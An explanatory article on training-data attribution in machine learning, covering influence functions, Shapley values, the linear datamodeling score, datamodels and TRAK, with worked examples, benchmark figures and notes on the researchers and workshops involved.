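# Datamodels and TRAK: tracing model behavior to training data

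## What data attribution asks, how answers are scored, and who works on it

Data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's behavior depends on the individual examples in its training data. Researchers use it to explain odd predictions, to find mislabeled or deliberately poisoned examples, and to choose better training sets. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) lists it as one of three ways to explain models, along with feature attribution, which looks for the parts of an input that drive a prediction, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal components.

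Aleksander Mądry's lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned data attribution into the problem of predicting what a model would output if trained on a different subset of the data. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues learned to make that prediction from hundreds of thousands of retrained models. In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues computed similar scores from only a handful of models.

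### Which training images are responsible?

Suppose an image classifier labels a photo of a cat as a dog, and its developer wants to know which training images caused the error. The training set may have many dogs on sofas like the one in the photo, or someone may have mislabeled a few cats.

The training set is a list of n examples, each an input with its label. The learning algorithm is the full procedure that turns a training set into a model, including the network's architecture and the optimizer settings. The cat photo is the target example. The model output is one number that describes the trained model's behavior on the target example. It could be the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, or the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong class. For the cat photo, the margin is negative because the model scored "dog" higher than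 "cat". A data attribution method gives every training example a score for its effect on the model output. Each target example gets its own list of n scores.

The obvious way to measure the effect of one training image is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the image, training again and seeing how far the margin moves. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photos in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With heavily optimized code, Ilyas and colleagues could train a small network on half of them in 17 seconds on one data-center GPU. At that speed, retraining once for each image would take almost ten days, and training on the full set is slower. Retraining once for each training example would be impossible for a large language model, because a single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

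Ten days of computing is feasible for CIFAR-10, but random variation between training runs would make the results nearly useless. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can give the cat photo different margins. Suppose this variation is 100 times as large as the effect of one image. Even if we averaged 10,000 models trained with the image and 10,000 trained without it, the error in the estimated effect would typically be larger than the effect itself.

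Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the part of the error that a better method could remove from the part that it could not. Write f for the output of an actual training run on some chosen dataset, and f̂ for a method's prediction of it. Averaged over the randomness of training,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

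The first term on the right is zero if the method predicts the average output perfectly. The second is the spread of outputs around that average, and it does not depend on the method. So most attribution methods describe the learning algorithm, predicting how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without this image. The developer of the cat classifier would probably prefer a prediction about the particular model they have. Ilyas and Engstrom make this possible by fixing the initial parameters and the data order.

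### Influence functions and retraining by sampling

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang's 2017 paper made them a standard tool for machine learning. The idea is to avoid retraining altogether. Instead of deleting a training example, one asks how the output would change if the example counted very slightly more in training, and calculus supplies the answer:

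$$\tau(z)_i = -\,\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star).$$

Here z is the target example, zᵢ is the training example, and θ* stands for the parameters of the trained model. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient of the loss L on zᵢ gives the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest, and extra weight on zᵢ pulls the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the pull into an actual movement: the parameters shift a long way where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it is steep. The gradient of f, finally, converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the model output. (Park and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign,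 which reverses every score.)

A model with a single parameter shows how good the estimate can be. The training set is ten numbers with mean 5, one of them 14, and the "model" is their mean, which minimizes half the average squared distance to the data. The Hessian is 1, so the influence score of the 14 is 14 − 5 = 9. Deleting an example removes its one-tenth share of the weight, so the predicted change in the mean is −0.9. The mean of the other nine numbers is 4, so the actual change is −1, and the gap between the predicted and actual changes shrinks with more data.

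The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss around it is shaped like a smooth bowl. Both assumptions hold for linear and logistic regression, where influence functions work very well, but they may not hold for a deep network. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters also has a trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. In the reading-group slides *Data Attribution*, Cherian goes through several such workarounds and concludes that it is unclear which is best.

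Sampling methods retrain models on random subsets of the data. To estimate empirical influence, researchers train many such models and, for each training image, compare the average output of the models trained on that image with the average output of the rest. Each model contributes to the estimate for every image, so this takes much less training than leave-one-out retraining.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a more elaborate average. Let V(S) be some measure of performance, such as test accuracy, for a model trained on the subset S. The Shapley value of example i is

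$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where D is the full training set. In words, it is the average improvement from adding example i, with every size of S counting equally. Take two training examples and an accuracy of 50% with neither, 70% with the first alone, 60% with the second alone and 75% with both. The first example adds 20 points to the empty set and 15 points to the second example, so its value is 17.5. The second gets 7.5, and together they account for the full gain of 25. Part of the appeal is axiomatic. An example that never changes V gets zero, and two examples that always contribute equally get equal scores.

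The number of subsets doubles with each additional training example, so researchers sample them. According to Park and colleagues, sampling methods, which include datamodels, attribute the predictions of deep networks more accurately than influence functions do, but require training thousands or tens of thousands of models.

### The linear datamodeling score

These methods produce scores with different meanings, so comparing them requires a common test. Park and colleagues proposed one based on additivity, the assumption that the effect of a group of training examples is the sum of their individual scores. Almost every method relies on this assumption. It is explicit in Shapley values and datamodels, and it enters influence functions through a first-order approximation.

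Additivity is false in some cases. Suppose two training photos are nearly identical, and either is enough to teach the model something. Deleting one changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each a score of zero, and the sum wrongly predicts that deleting both will change nothing. Retraining on random halves of the data does better because the other photo is missing about half the time. Each photo then gets about half the credit, and the prediction for deleting both is right, though the prediction for deleting just one is now too large. Ilyas and Engstrom also note that some standard training routines respond so erratically to small changes in the data weights that no additive method can predict them well, so they use only smoother versions of those routines.

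With additivity, any list of scores gives counterfactual predictions. The predicted output of a model trained on some subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how good these predictions are. An evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples, trains a model on each and records its output on the target example. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded and predicted outputs. It is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A method's overall LDS is the average over many target examples.

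Take four training examples with attribution scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and four subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Predicted output | True output | Predicted rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 |
| {3, 4} | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

The scores rank the best and worst subsets correctly but swap the middle two. The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2. Spearman's formula for four items gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

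The predicted outputs in the table are far from the true values, 4 against 2.0 for instance, but the LDS does not measure this error. Doubling every score would leave the LDS unchanged, and so would adding a constant to every score, since all the subsets are the same size. A method can therefore have a good LDS and still be useless for predicting how much the margin will change. Ilyas and Engstrom treat this as a separate failing, and criticize earlier methods for large absolute errors as well as modest correlations. The LDS also depends on α, so figures from papers that use different fractions are not directly comparable. Ilyas and Engstrom's own tests delete 1% of the training data at a time, a much smaller change than deleting half.

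Before the LDS, researchers often judged an attribution method by whether the training images it ranked highest resembled the target. Park and colleagues accept this as a sanity check but consider it subjective and unreliable. Two photos can look alike even when one has little effect on what the model does with the other, so a method that only retrieved similar-looking pictures would pass this check even if it couldn't predict the effects of retraining. They found that scores based on similarity between a model's internal representations often gave convincing examples but poor counterfactual predictions. They also considered testing methods on a practical task, such as finding mislabeled data, but thought the results would depend too much on the task.

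The remaining alternative is to compare scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine algorithms on models ranging from logistic regression to a small text generator. All nine predicted leave-one-out effects better than chance on logistic regression, but none did on neural networks. When measured by the LDS on neural networks, six of the nine beat chance, TRAK by a wide margin. The most likely explanation is that noise from random seeds hides the effect of removing one example but not the effect of removing a large group. The LDS also takes fairly little compute for a test that involves retraining. Park and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 500 models, which can be reused for every method and every target example.

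### The researchers and their meeting places

Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min (Sam) Park, Logan Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Mądry wrote the datamodels paper while at MIT. The same group wrote the TRAK paper, with Kristian Georgiev in place of Engstrom. Park is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on the security and privacy of its Gemini models, according to Park's homepage. Ilyas went to Stanford on a fellowship in autumn 2024, according to Stanford Statistics' *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* (2024), and may now be an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The source for the Carnegie Mellon post is Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*, which the site's reviewers declined in April 2026. Engstrom's homepage, which lists work from 2025, describes Engstrom as a final-year doctoral student under Mądry at MIT. Mądry became OpenAI's head of preparedness and later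 left to start a venture on the economics of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge.

Ilyas, Park and Engstrom also helped organize the 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, with Tolga Bolukbasi, Kelvin Guu, Ellie Pavlick and Anders Søgaard. NeurIPS lists Ilyas, Park, Engstrom and Bolukbasi as organizers of the second edition, held in Vancouver in December 2024, along with Elisa Nguyen and Sadhika Malladi.

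The workshop covered much more than training data. The NeurIPS (2024) call for papers invited work on attributing a model's behavior to its data, algorithm, architecture or scale, and on identifying which components inside a model account for a given ability. The 2023 contributors included Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who are known for work on the internals of language models. A 2024 talk by Jack Merullo, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yanai Elazar connected training data to model internals. In two language models, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, a simple linear representation of a type of fact formed once the subjects and objects of such facts had appeared together in the training text about one to two thousand times.

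The workshop does not seem to have met in 2025. Its next meeting is due on 12 December 2026 in Sydney, one of three cities where NeurIPS (2026) is holding workshops. Its new name, *ATTRIB: Workshop on Data Attribution and Provenance*, suggests a return to questions about data. Ilyas, Park and Nguyen are organizing it with Sarah Cen, Bálint Mucsányi and Theodora Worledge.

*Data Attribution at Scale* (Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024), the notes to a tutorial at ICML, another major conference, serves as a kind of textbook for newcomers. The tutorial concentrates on "predictive data attribution", which forecasts the result of training on different data. It treats this as an old statistical problem under the name weighted refitting, where the task is to work out what the refitted model would do if every training example were given a new weight. Deleting an example means setting its weight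 to zero.

Others can use these methods through two open-source libraries. Park and colleagues released trak with their paper. Deng and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Michigan, built dattri, which gives TRAK, influence functions and two other families of method a common interface for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit. It also supplies trained models for its benchmarks, so researchers can compute an LDS for a new attribution method without first training hundreds of networks.

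## Datamodels: learning to predict outputs from many retrained models

The LDS tests attribution scores using networks retrained on random subsets of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues use networks retrained this way to produce the scores. They use regression to fit a function, called a datamodel, that predicts a retrained network's margin on the target example from the list of training examples in its subset.

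### How to fit a datamodel

Draw a random subset S containing a fraction α of the training examples. Train a network on S, run it on the target example and record the margin f(S). Then write S as a vector x of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each example in the subset. With five training images, the subset {1, 3, 4} becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). After m rounds there are m vectors, each paired with a margin, and the last step is to find the weights θ that minimize

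$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f(S_j)-\theta_0-\theta^\top x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i|.$$

The first term is the average squared error of a linear prediction, which is a constant θ₀ plus the weights of the examples in the subset. These weights are the attribution scores. The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets small weights to exactly zero. It is based on a guess that most of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 don't affect the model's output on any one photo of a cat. The penalty's strength λ is chosen separately for each target example using held-out networks. Without the penalty, a linear model fitted to 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 networks with the best λ.

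The margin also works better than more obvious outputs. Correctness is a poor choice because, for over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, every network was right or every network was wrong, which leaves nothing to fit for those images. Least-squares regression works best when the noise follows a normal distribution. When Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same subset, the margins were consistent with a normal distribution, but the loss and the probability of the correct class were not.

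Training takes by far the most compute, but the same networks can be used for every target example because the training subsets do not depend on the target. Running a trained network on one more photo takes almost no compute. Ilyas and colleagues ran each CIFAR-10 network on all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images, then fitted a separate regression for each of the 60,000 images, using the same vectors x. When the target was a training image, they left out the networks that had trained on it. Standard regression software ran out of memory or never finished, so they wrote their own.

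At α = 0.5, they trained 300,000 copies of ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. This takes about a week on a machine with eight data-center GPUs, which can train about 40,000 copies a day. They also trained 150,000 copies of the larger ResNet-18 on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images labeled by land use. Counting the pools for other values of α, they trained about four million networks. Networks trained on half of CIFAR-10 classify 90% of test images correctly, while those trained on half of FMoW, which has 62 classes, classify only 26% correctly.

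### How accurate the predictions are

To test the CIFAR-10 datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. Pooling many test photos inflates this figure somewhat, because an easy photo has a higher margin than a hard one whichever half the network trains on, and that alone would produce a correlation. But the linear relationship also held for each of three random photos they plotted separately.

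Predicting the effect of a deliberate removal is harder. The removed images are not chosen at random, and the remaining training set is almost complete, whereas Ilyas and colleagues fitted these datamodels to random halves of CIFAR-10 and random three-quarters of FMoW. The predicted drop in the margin is the sum of the removed images' weights. For each target, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images and retrained up to 20 times per removal. They chose the images by highest datamodel weight, lowest datamodel weight, or the rankings of three other attribution methods. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW.

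They also looked for removals that would make the predictions fail. Deleting up to 2,560 images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted. Deleting as many as 10,240 high-weight images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, made the predictions noisier, but they still correlated strongly with the actual effects. Datamodels fitted to ResNet-9 also predicted the effects of removals on ResNet-18, though less accurately.

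### The smallest removal that flips a prediction

Linear datamodels can help estimate how many training images must be removed before networks misclassify a given photo. Testing every subset is infeasible, but the datamodel narrows the search by predicting that, for any k, removing the k images with the highest weights will hurt most. Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 images, retrained 20 networks each time, and interpolated to find the k at which the average margin would reach zero. When they retrained with the estimated number of images removed, only 67% of the photos were misclassified. Raising each k by a fifth increased this to 92%.

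Removing a small set of chosen training images is enough to flip the prediction for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The paper's introduction gives the size of that set as below 200 and its detailed results give 250 or less, which is 0.4% to 0.5% of the training set. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 is enough, while the best rival method needed more than 600 to flip the same share. These numbers are upper bounds on how few images must be removed, since a better search might find smaller sets. A prediction counts as flipped when the networks' average margin falls below zero, which does not quite guarantee that most of the networks get the image wrong.

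Flipping a prediction takes far fewer images when they are mislabeled rather than removed. Ilyas and colleagues kept the high-weight images in the training set but relabeled them as the wrong class that networks already scored highest for the target. For half of the test images, 35 such changes were enough to flip the prediction. A prediction that flips when images are removed depended on those images, but mislabeled images can flip even a prediction with plenty of other support, because they train networks toward a wrong answer.

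### What the subset size changes

The weights can depend strongly on α. Suppose ten training images are interchangeable, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Without the L1 penalty, each image's weight is its average effect on the output, which equals the probability that the other nine are all missing, (1 − α)⁹. This is 0.39 at α = 0.1 but only 0.002 at α = 0.5, where the penalty would probably set it to zero.

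Small training subsets reveal the effects of large groups of images because they sometimes leave out a whole group. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of images of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains plenty of these images, no single one makes a difference, and the datamodel gives each very little weight even though networks depend on them as a group.

Large subsets work better for an unusual photo that networks classify correctly only because the training set contains one or two near-duplicates. When most of the training data is present, the effect of removing those near-duplicates is easier to detect. At α = 0.1, each image is missing from nine in ten subsets and the networks are much less accurate (72% on CIFAR-10), so the regression tends to spread weight across many vaguely similar images. In a simulation that replaced the neural network with linear regression, higher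 values of α gave better predictions for rare features, and lower values gave better predictions for common ones.

But the number of duplicates matters. For one CIFAR-10 photo, the datamodel at α = 0.1 found a set of near-duplicates that the one at α = 0.5 missed. This fits the calculation above, since a large enough set of duplicates is a large group.

No value of α gives accurate weights for every question. In the ten-image example, deleting all ten images lowers the output by 1, but the weights predict a drop of 0.02 at α = 0.5 and 3.9 at α = 0.1.

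### Why a linear fit works at all

Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have "very little justification" for expecting a linear function to describe the training of a deep network. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, offer a partial explanation that requires no theory of neural networks. Any function of a subset can be split into a constant, a contribution from each example, a contribution from each pair, each triple, and so on. Take the earlier case of two near-duplicates, where the output is 1 if either is present. Let s be +1 for an image in the subset and −1 for an image left out. At α = 0.5 the split is

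$$f=\tfrac34+\tfrac14 s_1+\tfrac14 s_2-\tfrac14 s_1s_2.$$

The best linear datamodel keeps every term except the last. It predicts 1.25 with both images, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, whereas the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, in general, the average squared error of the best linear datamodel is the sum of the squared coefficients on pairs and larger groups, which here is 1/16.

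Ilyas and colleagues also prove that, without a penalty, each weight equals the average output with the example minus the average output without it. This is the empirical influence described in the previous section, so in principle the regression adds nothing new. In their tests, however, datamodels predicted outputs much more accurately than published estimates of empirical influence did. They examine the L1 penalty, the larger number of networks and the use of margins as possible reasons.

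The theorem leaves open why the interactions between examples should be small. Saunshi and colleagues appeal to noise stability, the tendency of networks trained on two overlapping subsets to give similar outputs. Let ρ measure the overlap, from 0 for two independently drawn subsets to 1 for identical ones, and let h̄(ρ) be the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output. Then

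$$\frac{\text{squared error of the best linear datamodel}}{\text{average squared output}}\;\le\;\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In experiments on 1,000 test images, h̄ was above 0.9 for about 44% of the images, and the estimated error ratio was below 0.1 for almost half. The fit was worst for images with margins near zero.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average squared output includes the square of the average output. If a photo's margin averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, predicting 10 every time gives an error ratio below 1% without identifying any relevant training images. Near the decision boundary, where margins average close to zero, the same ratio would make the fit look worse even if the weights were equally good. A better measure would compare the error with how much the output varies between subsets.

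The more practical contribution is an efficient way to estimate this error. The unnormalized stability is a polynomial in ρ. Its constant term comes from the average output, its linear coefficient from single examples, and its higher coefficients from interactions between examples. Measuring stability at a few values of ρ therefore gives an estimate of how good the best linear datamodel would be, without fitting it. The number of networks this takes depends on the desired precision but not on the training set size.

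Saunshi and colleagues also show how badly additivity can fail. They consider a photo that networks classify correctly only if more than half of a group of related images is in the training set. If the group has 19 images, deleting ten of them from the full training set takes the output from 1 to 0. At α = 0.75, however, one image matters only when exactly nine of the other 18 are present, so its weight is 0.014 and ten weights add up to a predicted drop of 0.14. With 39 images and a threshold of 20, the predicted drop for deleting 20 is only 0.011.

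Datamodels may avoid this problem because they predict the margin. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so the first few deletions barely change them, but a margin can keep growing as a network becomes more confident. If the probability is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the number of related images, a margin defined as the log of the odds is exactly linear in that number, and the weights add up correctly. Real networks may not follow such a curve, however.

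### Redundant data and nonlinear datamodels

Some failures occur whichever output is chosen. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise, as when a question requires two facts and two sources teach each fact. All four groups play the same role, so any symmetric method must give them the same score. Their Shapley values, for example, are each 1/4.

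| Subset | Sum of scores | True output |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {3, 4} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {2, 4} | 1/2 | 1 |

The scores are exact, but they give the same prediction for {1, 2} and {1, 3}. More retraining would not help, since a linear datamodel fitted to these six subsets would predict 2/3 for all of them. The LDS is undefined because identical predictions cannot be ranked.

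One remedy is to add a term for every pair of groups, every triple and so on, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. Heidari and colleagues use a sum of a few products instead:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(a_{rj}+b_{rj}x_j\big),$$

where d is the number of groups and xⱼ is 1 if group j is in the subset. This takes 2dR numbers, and each product can involve all d groups at once. The example above needs four products:

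$$1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)-(1-x_3)(1-x_4)+(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)(1-x_4).$$

For {1, 2} this gives 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for {1, 3} it gives 1. This form is called TNDM-CP. An alternative, TNDM-TT, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group, and depends on the order of the groups.

Their main test has the same structure as the example. They trained small transformers from scratch to do chains of addition modulo 31, such as starting at 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 to get 16. Each shift has its own symbol, whose meaning the network must learn from data. For each sequence of shifts, three interchangeable groups of training data teach one shift and three others teach another, while background data always covers the remaining one. There were 24 groups, and the output was the log probability of the correct final answer. In the table, prediction error is the squared error divided by the variance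 of the outputs, so always guessing the mean would score about 1. The last column gives the error, in log probability, in predicting the effect of deleting all three groups that teach one shift.

| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
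| Kernel (RBF) | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear datamodel, which suggests that its error comes from its linear form rather than a shortage of data. TNDM-TT cut the linear model's error by 89%. But Heidari and colleagues designed the task to contain strong interactions, and one of the two group orders they tried for TNDM-TT used the known structure.

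The gain was smaller on a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 96 times on combinations of ten small groups of documents linking people to sports and kinds of music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out outputs, and a single TNDM-CP explained 67%. Adding pair terms to the linear datamodel did not help. The percentages are averages over 15 ways of splitting the same runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 8 percentage points, so the improvement is plausible but not large compared with the spread. Averaging several TNDM-CP fits raised the figure to 73%.

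Other results favor simpler nonlinear methods. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify news articles, polynomial and kernel datamodels recovered Shapley and Banzhaf values (a similar average over subsets) more accurately overall than tensor networks. Better predictions also did not always lead to better choices of data. In the 24-group task, the researchers used each datamodel fitted to 1,024 subsets to choose the best three groups to train on for each of ten sequences of shifts. The groups chosen with TNDM-TT covered both required shifts in eight cases, no more than with the linear datamodel, while those chosen with the kernel datamodel and TNDM-CP covered both in all ten.

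This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because removing one image in 50,000 is very different from removing one of three sources for a fact, and a random half of CIFAR-10 rarely lacks all the images of one kind. Additivity is most doubtful when the training data comes in a few large blocks that overlap or depend on each other. It is unknown whether tensor networks would improve on linear datamodels for tens of thousands of individual training examples. The largest experiment by Heidari and colleagues had 500 units, which were worked examples to place in a language model's prompt, so it involved no retraining.

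## TRAK: estimating the scores from a few trained models

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks to fit their main CIFAR-10 datamodels. TRAK, which Park and colleagues presented at ICML in 2023, typically needs between 5 and 100 networks. Like influence functions, it uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing training images, instead of observing that effect directly. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. A kernel measures how similar two examples are, here by the inner product of their gradients. "After" means the gradients come from the network at the end of training.

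### The five steps

Influence functions work well for logistic regression but poorly for deep networks. TRAK therefore replaces the network with a logistic regression that should behave like it, and computes the scores for that simpler model.

The first step is to linearize the network. TRAK's usual model output is the log odds of the correct class, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. This is close to the margin. Near the trained parameters θ*,

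$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^\star)+\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta-\theta^\star).$$

The standard loss for a classifier, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression. Replacing f with its linear approximation turns training the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels. Treating the problem as "correct class against everything else" also requires only one regression, while comparing every pair of classes would require about a million for ImageNet, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes.

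Each gradient has one entry for every parameter in the network, often millions. The second step multiplies it by a random matrix to reduce it to k numbers, with k between 4,000 and 20,000 in the main tests. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection probably preserves, to a good approximation, the inner products between gradients, which determine how a linearized model learns. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, the random matrix would fill more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues wrote GPU code that generates its entries as needed without storing them.

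The third step estimates the effect of deleting each training example. Starting from the trained parameters, it takes one step of Newton's method, an optimization routine that uses both slope and curvature, on the remaining examples. For logistic regression, a single step usually lands close to the refitted model. After some simplification, the scores are

$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q.$$

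Here φ(z) is the projected gradient of the target example, and each row of Φ is the projected gradient of one training example. Q is a diagonal matrix holding one minus the correct-class probability of each training example. A training example that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence has little effect on the parameters, so Q shrinks its score. ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian, but has only k rows and columns.

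The full Newton formula also has a set of curvature weights and a correction for examples with unusual gradients. On CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, dropping the correction did not change the LDS, and dropping the weights raised it from 0.430 to 0.499. Dropping the inverse matrix, however, lowered the LDS to 0.056.

The fourth step averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, because a single network's gradients partly reflect its random seed. Using subsets also helps with near-duplicate examples, since some networks will have seen only one of the near-duplicates. TRAK averages Q and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages. This gave an LDS of 0.499 on CIFAR-2, compared with 0.416 for averaging the finished scores.

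The last step, soft thresholding, moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any score smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. The reasoning is the same as for the L1 penalty in datamodels. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes.

### A worked example

Suppose a single network has three training examples, and projection has reduced each gradient to two numbers. The target's projected gradient is (1, 0). Then

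$$\Phi^\top\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}=\left(\tfrac23,\,-\tfrac13\right).$$

The inner product of this last vector with each training gradient gives the scores before Q. The final column uses a threshold of 0.05.

| Training example | Gradient | Correct-class probability | Before Q | After Q | After threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
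| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −1/3 | −0.167 | −0.117 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.017 |

Example 1 has the same gradient as the target and the highest score before Q is applied. But the network already assigns 90% probability to the example's correct label, so Q reduces its score to a tenth.

Example 2 has the largest score in absolute value, although its gradient is orthogonal to the target's and a method that only compared gradients would give it a score of zero. Example 2 affects the target through example 3. More weight on example 2 raises the second parameter, which makes the model more confident about example 3. Example 3 then has a smaller effect on both parameters, so the first parameter falls and lowers the target's output.

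### Speed and accuracy in the 2023 tests

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on four classification tasks. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the five outputs. The last column of the table below compares total computing time on one GPU.

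| Task | TRAK: models | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models | Datamodels: LDS | Datamodel time ÷ TRAK time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 0.162 | 167 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 | 125 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 | 275 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.145 | 180 |

In the same comparison, neither influence functions nor TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, scored above 0.114 on any task.

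The table is somewhat unfair to datamodels, which improve with more networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained sixty times as many as the 5,000 used here for CIFAR-10, and datamodels can overtake TRAK with enough computing time. But TRAK also improves with more networks, and reached 0.413 on CIFAR-10 with 100.

Training can also stop early. With 100 networks and a small projection (k = 1,000), the CIFAR-10 LDS was 0.100 after one pass through the data, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. Several snapshots from one training run can replace separate networks. At k = 4,000, 100 snapshots from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 independent runs.

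TRAK and datamodels often give individual images different scores. Among the CIFAR-10 training images with nonzero datamodel weights, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.26, even when TRAK used 100 networks. For the other gradient methods, the correlation with datamodels was between 0.00 and 0.03. TRAK and datamodels can still have similar LDS results because each prediction in the LDS adds up the scores of half the training set, so many errors in individual scores can cancel. Datamodel weights also contain errors. The two methods will probably give different lists of the ten images that mattered most for a prediction.

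### How large the errors are

TRAK makes several successive approximations, and a good LDS doesn't show which of them make its estimates less accurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error from each one relative to the true influence, which is found by exact leave-one-out retraining.

They consider two extremes. In one, the target is itself the training example in question, so the influence should be large. In the other, the target is unrelated to the training data. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of parameters, and B the length of the true parameter vector, which should be much larger than 1 in a big model. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

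| Quantity | Target is the training example | Target is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearizing | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the Newton step | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| TRAK score after projection | (B²/n) × (k/d) | (B/n) × √(k/d) |

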